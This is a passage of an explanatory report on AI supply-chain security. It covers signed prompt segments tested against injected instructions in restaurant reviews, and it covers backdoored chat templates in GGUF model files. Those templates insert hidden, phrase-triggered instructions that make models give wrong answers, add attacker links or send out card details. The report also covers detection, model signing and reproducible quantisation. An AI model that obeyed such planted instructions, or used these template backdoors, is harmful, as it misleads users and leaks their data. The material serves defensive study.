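Before the prompt reaches the model, a separate program called the security gateway recomputes each digest and verifies each signature. If any check fails, the gateway rejects the whole prompt. It can also remove the signatures to save space, because the model does not use them.

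The gateway has to be outside the model because a language model can't reliably do the long, exact calculation that verification requires. If asked whether a signature was valid, the model would give a plausible answer that might be wrong. An attacker could also influence that answer through the prompt, because the model would have to read the suspicious text before judging it. An ordinary program gives the same result every time and doesn't follow instructions in the text it checks.

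However, the gateway can't make the model follow the labels. Current models aren't trained to use them, so Peh explains them at the start of the prompt and tells the model never to follow commands in untrusted segments. As with any other instruction, whether the model follows this one depends on its training.

### What Peh's experiment tested

In October 2025, Peh tested the method with a restaurant-review task on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model processed 100 reviews, half of which contained an added instruction to output a false rating. The attacker's text imitated the end of the review and the start of a system message. Peh ran the test three times with ordinary prompts and three times with fenced prompts, for 150 attacks per model in each condition.

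| Model | Successful attacks, ordinary prompt | Successful attacks, fenced prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 141 of 150 (94.0%) | 0 of 150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 119 of 150 (79.3%) | 0 of 150 |
| Both | 260 of 300 (86.7%) | 0 of 300 |

This is a large difference, but the experiment doesn't show that the signatures caused it. The fenced prompts had signatures, labels and an explicit instruction to ignore commands in the reviews, while the ordinary prompts had none. Peh didn't test prompts that had the labels and the instruction but no signatures. Since the models couldn't verify the signatures, they would probably have done about as well without them.

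The 300 attacks also used one basic technique, and the repeated runs seem to have used the same reviews, so they provide less evidence than 300 independent attempts would. Peh acknowledges that the results are preliminary. An attacker who knew about the labels could try to persuade the model to disregard them, perhaps by presenting a command as part of the task. The experiment measured only whether attacks succeeded, so it is unclear whether the added instructions made the ratings of harmless reviews less accurate.

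The signatures matter when an attacker forges a label. Peh tested this once, with a review that contained a false closing tag followed by a false "trusted" segment. The gateway found the invalid signature and rejected the prompt. This shows that the software can detect a forged label, but not that it handles every malformed tag correctly.

Creating and verifying two segments took an average of 2.24 milliseconds per prompt, about 0.04% of the total running time, so the delay from signing is not a serious objection. Managing the keys will take more work. The experiment used a single key, but Peh recommends separate keys for different levels of trust.

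### When signed segments would help

If one application receives the review, builds the prompt and sends it straight to the model, it may not need signatures to prevent forged tags. It can already distinguish the customer's text from the rest of the prompt and rewrite any tag characters in that text so they count as ordinary text. Signatures are more useful when several systems handle the segments. For instance, a company might label documents as they enter a database and use them in prompts months later. With signatures, the gateway could detect whether anyone had changed a document or its label in the meantime.

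Verifying each segment separately doesn't reveal whether one has been removed or replaced with an older version. Suppose a prompt has one trusted segment containing the task and another containing a safety rule. Somebody who can edit the stored prompt could delete the safety segment, and the remaining signatures would still be valid. They could also replace it with an older signed version, because Peh's verification procedure doesn't check a segment's age. The application could prevent both by signing a list of the current segments' digests in the right order. Implementers should also sign the lengths of C and M, because the formula joins the two without marking where one ends and the other begins.

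Fencing would have done little to prevent the incidents at Amazon and xAI unless the companies had also controlled who could sign prompts. Peh assumes that the application's code is trustworthy, but the Amazon attacker changed that code. xAI could have blocked the May edit by giving the signing key only to its review system. In July, the obsolete instructions came from xAI's own software, which might have signed them as trusted or included an old signature that was still valid.

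The labels might not have stopped Grok from repeating the accusations in users' profiles either. A model can treat a profile as untrusted and still quote it when a user asks. To prevent that, xAI would have needed a rule about what Grok may repeat in public, regardless of who wrote it.

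## Prompt templates inside model packages, and the signing of whole models

A chat template is often the last software to handle a prompt before it reaches the model. The template adds the markers that separate the system prompt from the user's messages, and people who run openly published models on their own machines usually get it in the same download as the model. Anyone who edits the template can add instructions after a company's checks have finished, so the model may receive different text even if the company approves its system prompt, signs it and checks it before every request.

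### How a chat template works

A model works worse if the markers from its training are missing or wrong. To reproduce them, the chat template typically:

1. Writes a marker that opens the system section, then the system prompt and a closing marker.
2. Goes through the messages in order and puts markers around each one to show whose it is.
3. Adds any tool definitions in the form the model learned.
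4. Ends with the marker that opens the model's reply.

Most chat templates are written in Jinja2, a language with loops and conditionals, so they are part text and part code. They run on every request and can produce different text depending on what the user typed.

Some publishers put the template in a file beside the weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Others use GGUF, a single-file format popular for running compressed models on ordinary computers. A GGUF file has a header, a list of named settings that includes the template, and the weights. In April 2026, Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, had about 1.8 million GGUF files containing only 3,130 distinct templates, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026).

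A model's maker usually publishes the uncompressed weights, and volunteers convert them into GGUF files. A dishonest volunteer can use ordinary tools to replace the prompt template without changing any of the weights.

### What tampered templates did

Pillar Security disclosed the problem in July 2025, in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025). The larger study that followed tested 18 open models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers modified each template to put a hidden instruction ahead of the developer's system prompt if the user's latest message contained a certain ordinary phrase. Otherwise, the template produced the same text as the original.

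In the first test, the hidden instruction was to answer factual questions wrongly but plausibly. Each model answered 500 questions under each condition. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Correct answers, original template | Correct answers, tampered template and phrase present |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
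| Qwen3 8B | 92.8% | 29.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 93.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Average of all 18 | 89.6% | 14.8% |

The phrase alone, or the tampered template alone, changed accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points. That change probably came from the phrase, because without it the tampered template gives the model the same text as the original. A company that tests a downloaded model on a standard benchmark will therefore see normal scores unless a question contains the phrase.

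In the second test, the instruction was to include the attacker's web address in the answer. On average, models included a visible link about 90% of the time and a link hidden in the page's code 81% of the time. No model included either link without the phrase. Three of the models gave similar results in four programs for running models, as expected, since each program runs the same template.

The attack also worked on agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. It succeeded 68.9% of the time with GPT-OSS 20B, 60.9% with an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model and 19.2% with Qwen3 8B. Without the phrase, it succeeded at most 0.8% of the time. A defence that marks material from outside sources made no measurable difference, because the instruction wasn't in that material.

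In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent a customer's fictitious card details to the researchers' server in all four runs that reached the checkout, then completed the purchase normally. The set-up notes suggest that the researchers loaded the tampered template from a separate file when they started the model server. This affects the agent in the same way as embedding the template in the GGUF file, but a check of the GGUF file alone would miss the tampering.

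Fogel and colleagues argue that models which follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit. The Llama results fit this, but the study doesn't establish the cause. The tested models all date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones might refuse an instruction to steal card details. A tampered template would probably still be more likely to succeed against them than a poisoned web page, because its instruction arrives where developers normally put theirs.

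*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar attack on six open and three closed models, with success rates of up to 100%. The models classified sentences, and the hidden instruction made them choose the wrong category when a trigger word or sentence appeared. The results show that closed models follow such an instruction, but not that an outsider could deliver one, because the vendor normally controls the template on its own servers.

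### Finding a tampered template

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several tampered models to Hugging Face and documented one completed scan, which raised no warnings. One scan is a small sample, but the result isn't surprising, because the site's scanners look for malware, unsafe file formats and vulnerable software, and a template is ordinary text. Wang and colleagues also found that Hugging Face's checks missed their templates, and that a language model asked to judge them caught only a small fraction.

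Hugging Face decided in June 2025 that this was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download and deciding whether to trust it. Neither had committed to a fix when the study appeared.

Users can protect themselves by extracting the template and comparing it with the one the model's maker published. Fogel and colleagues released a program that compares digests of the two templates and, if they differ, shows the changed lines. They worry about false alarms because many organisations edit templates for good reasons, such as adding their own safety rules.

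Reviewing each distinct template once would reduce that problem. At five minutes each, one reviewer could check all 3,130 templates in about 260 hours, far less time than the backlog of suspicious skills on ClawHub would take. Hugging Face could then record the digests of reviewed templates and examine only new ones, including any that an attacker had edited. Five minutes may be too short to detect disguised code, but a reviewer could reject any template that is needlessly hard to read.

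A runtime check of the system prompt, like the one described for Grok, helps only if it examines the text after the chat template has run. Wang and colleagues' template adds its instruction to every request and relies on the model to detect the trigger, so checking the finished text of a single request would reveal it. The template in the other study adds its instruction only when the trigger phrase appears, so the check has to cover every request.

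### Signing a whole model

The OpenSSF Model Signing format, which NVIDIA also uses for skills, can protect the template together with the weights. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), the signature covers the digests of the files in a model's folder. The publisher's software:

1. Hashes every file in the folder.
2. Lists the file names and digests in a manifest.
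3. Signs the manifest, using a private key, a company certificate or a Sigstore login.
4. Saves the result in a separate signature file.

After downloading the folder, the user's software verifies that the expected publisher signed the manifest. It then hashes each file again and rejects the model if a file is missing, altered or unlisted.

Suppose a publisher signs a model with three files, and somebody who runs a download mirror adds a hidden instruction to the template:

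| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest after download | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | d₁ | d₁ | Match |
| tokenizer.json | d₂ | d₂ | Match |
| chat_template.jinja | d₃ | d₄ | Mismatch |

The signature is still valid here because nobody changed the manifest. Verification fails only when the software compares the template's digest with the one in the manifest, so a program that checked only the signature would accept the model.

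Replacing d₃ with d₄ in the manifest would invalidate the publisher's signature. As with agent cards, the attacker could still sign the new manifest with his own key or delete the signature, so the user's software has to check the signer's identity and reject unsigned models.

If the publisher had signed only weights.safetensors, the tampered download would have passed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack under partial signing, which it describes as common. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would have prevented the attack. Publishers should also sign any other text they ship. Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, mentions system prompts, tool instructions and response prefixes (words that software puts at the start of the model's answer).

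A signature on a GGUF file always covers the template, so a company that changes one word of the template can no longer use the original signature to verify the weights. If the model is a folder, the same change makes only one manifest entry stop matching. The company can verify d₁ and d₂ against the publisher's manifest, then sign its own manifest covering the new template.

Hashing a large model takes time, which discourages people from checking it every time they load it. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing takes up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and is small by current standards. Their system, Sentry, computes the digests on the GPU as the model loads, up to 269 times faster than their CPU baseline. It can also record a digest for each layer, so that someone who retrains a few layers can show that the rest are unchanged.

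Sentry checks data in the graphics processor's memory, but a chat template normally runs as ordinary software before anything reaches that processor. The template therefore needs a separate check. Hashing it takes almost no time because it is so short.

### When somebody converts the model

Many users never run the files the maker signed, because somebody else has quantised the model first. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, often about 4 instead of 16, so the model fits on a smaller computer. This changes the digest of the weights file, so the maker's signature no longer applies. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that fine-tuning and pruning have the same effect, so the model must be hashed and signed again after each step.

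The person who converts the model can sign the result, but the signature proves only who made the copy, as Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. Repeating the conversion would provide better evidence. If the same original and settings always gave the same bytes, anybody could convert the signed original and compare digests.

Liu and Tsai checked whether published files include enough information for this. Of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 contained model weights, and none of these recorded everything the procedure required. The original weights and calibration data (measurements that guide the rounding) were obtainable for up to 148, but all 198 lacked a full record of how the conversion software was built, and GGUF has no field for it.

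That record matters because some processors multiply and add in a single operation and round once, while others round twice. The small rounding differences can make the software choose different scaling factors and write different bytes. Turning off the combined operation gave identical files on both types of computer in the main test, with no significant loss of quality. A proposal to make this the default in llama.cpp, the conversion software in the study, was still open in September 2026.

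The situation is better than the 0 out of 198 result suggests. Liu and Tsai took four repositories that disclosed more than most, supplied the missing settings, and reproduced the weights of seven out of eight files exactly on a standard PC processor. They had to use the publisher's own calibration data. When they recomputed that data for one model, the values differed slightly, and 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the converted file changed.

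They propose that the converter sign a manifest containing the digest of the original weights, the conversion settings, the calibration data, the software environment and the other components, including the chat template. Independent parties would repeat the conversion and publish the results in a transparency log.

Anyone who adopts this needs to check the template separately. In most of their trials, Liu and Tsai compared the weights but not the GGUF settings, because the conversion software writes local file paths into those settings. The template is also stored there, so a file with a tampered template could still get a perfect score. The proposed manifest would record which template the converter used, but a person or program would still have to compare it with the maker's.

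Repeating the conversion also can't expose a malicious original. Earlier research produced models that behave normally until somebody quantises them, and an untampered conversion of such a model reproduces the harmful version exactly.

### What a bill of materials adds

A bill of materials lists the components of a product so that its owner can find them later. If researchers discover a harmful template, a company can search its bills of materials for the template's digest and find every affected product. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) describes their AI versions as covering models, datasets, frameworks, configurations and provenance.

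Prompts, templates and tool definitions aren't on that list, and it is unclear whether either format has dedicated fields for them. Both can list a file with its digest, which is enough for a system prompt or chat template saved as a separate file. A template inside a GGUF file needs its own entry, because the digest of the whole file can't be used to check whether another model contains the same template.

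Remote tool definitions are harder to list. A company could save the server's tools/list reply and record its digest, but that copy might be out of date the next day. Existing pinning tools also don't share a format, so a search by digest could miss the same definition recorded by a different pinning tool.

Koch describes a tool that builds a CycloneDX inventory from running systems, including agents, and marks each detail as declared, inferred or unresolved. This should be more reliable than a manually written list that isn't kept up to date.

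Listing a file in an inventory doesn't show that the file is safe. If a company downloads the tampered model from the example, its bill of materials will accurately list chat_template.jinja with digest d₄, even though the template is harmful. Koch makes the general point that listing components can't establish that a system meets its requirements. To detect the tampering, somebody has to compare d₄ with the publisher's d₃ or read the template.

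### How many models are signed, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue, NGC, since 2025. Elsewhere, signing seems to be rare. Fogel and colleagues say that GGUF files circulate without signatures or build records, and *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* reports that publishers on open hubs rarely sign a whole release. Both are general observations rather than counts.

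Signing a model also achieves little if nobody verifies the signature. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, checking a model as it downloads to a server is still a manual job. An add-on for Kubernetes, which many companies use to run their servers, can verify a model before the program that uses it starts. Red Hat distributes the add-on with its signing product, but the add-on verifies models only for programs that an administrator has labelled.

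Usability research on software signing suggests why uptake is slow. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) summarises this research as showing that developers' adoption of signing depends largely on how well it fits their existing tools and routines. Verifying a model currently fits badly because the user has to install another program, find out which key or identity to expect, and decide what to do if a file doesn't match. LM Studio's position leaves all of this to people who may not know that a model contains a template.

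Steady work on the tools can change this, as it has for ordinary software. After about a decade, volunteers can rebuild more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, and get identical files. For models, a few publishers could make a large difference. Liu and Tsai read 198 model descriptions. Of these, 19 included the release of the conversion software used, and 18 of those came from two publishers who include it in their standard text. If the conversion software recorded its settings and signed its output by default, most publishers wouldn't have to do anything.
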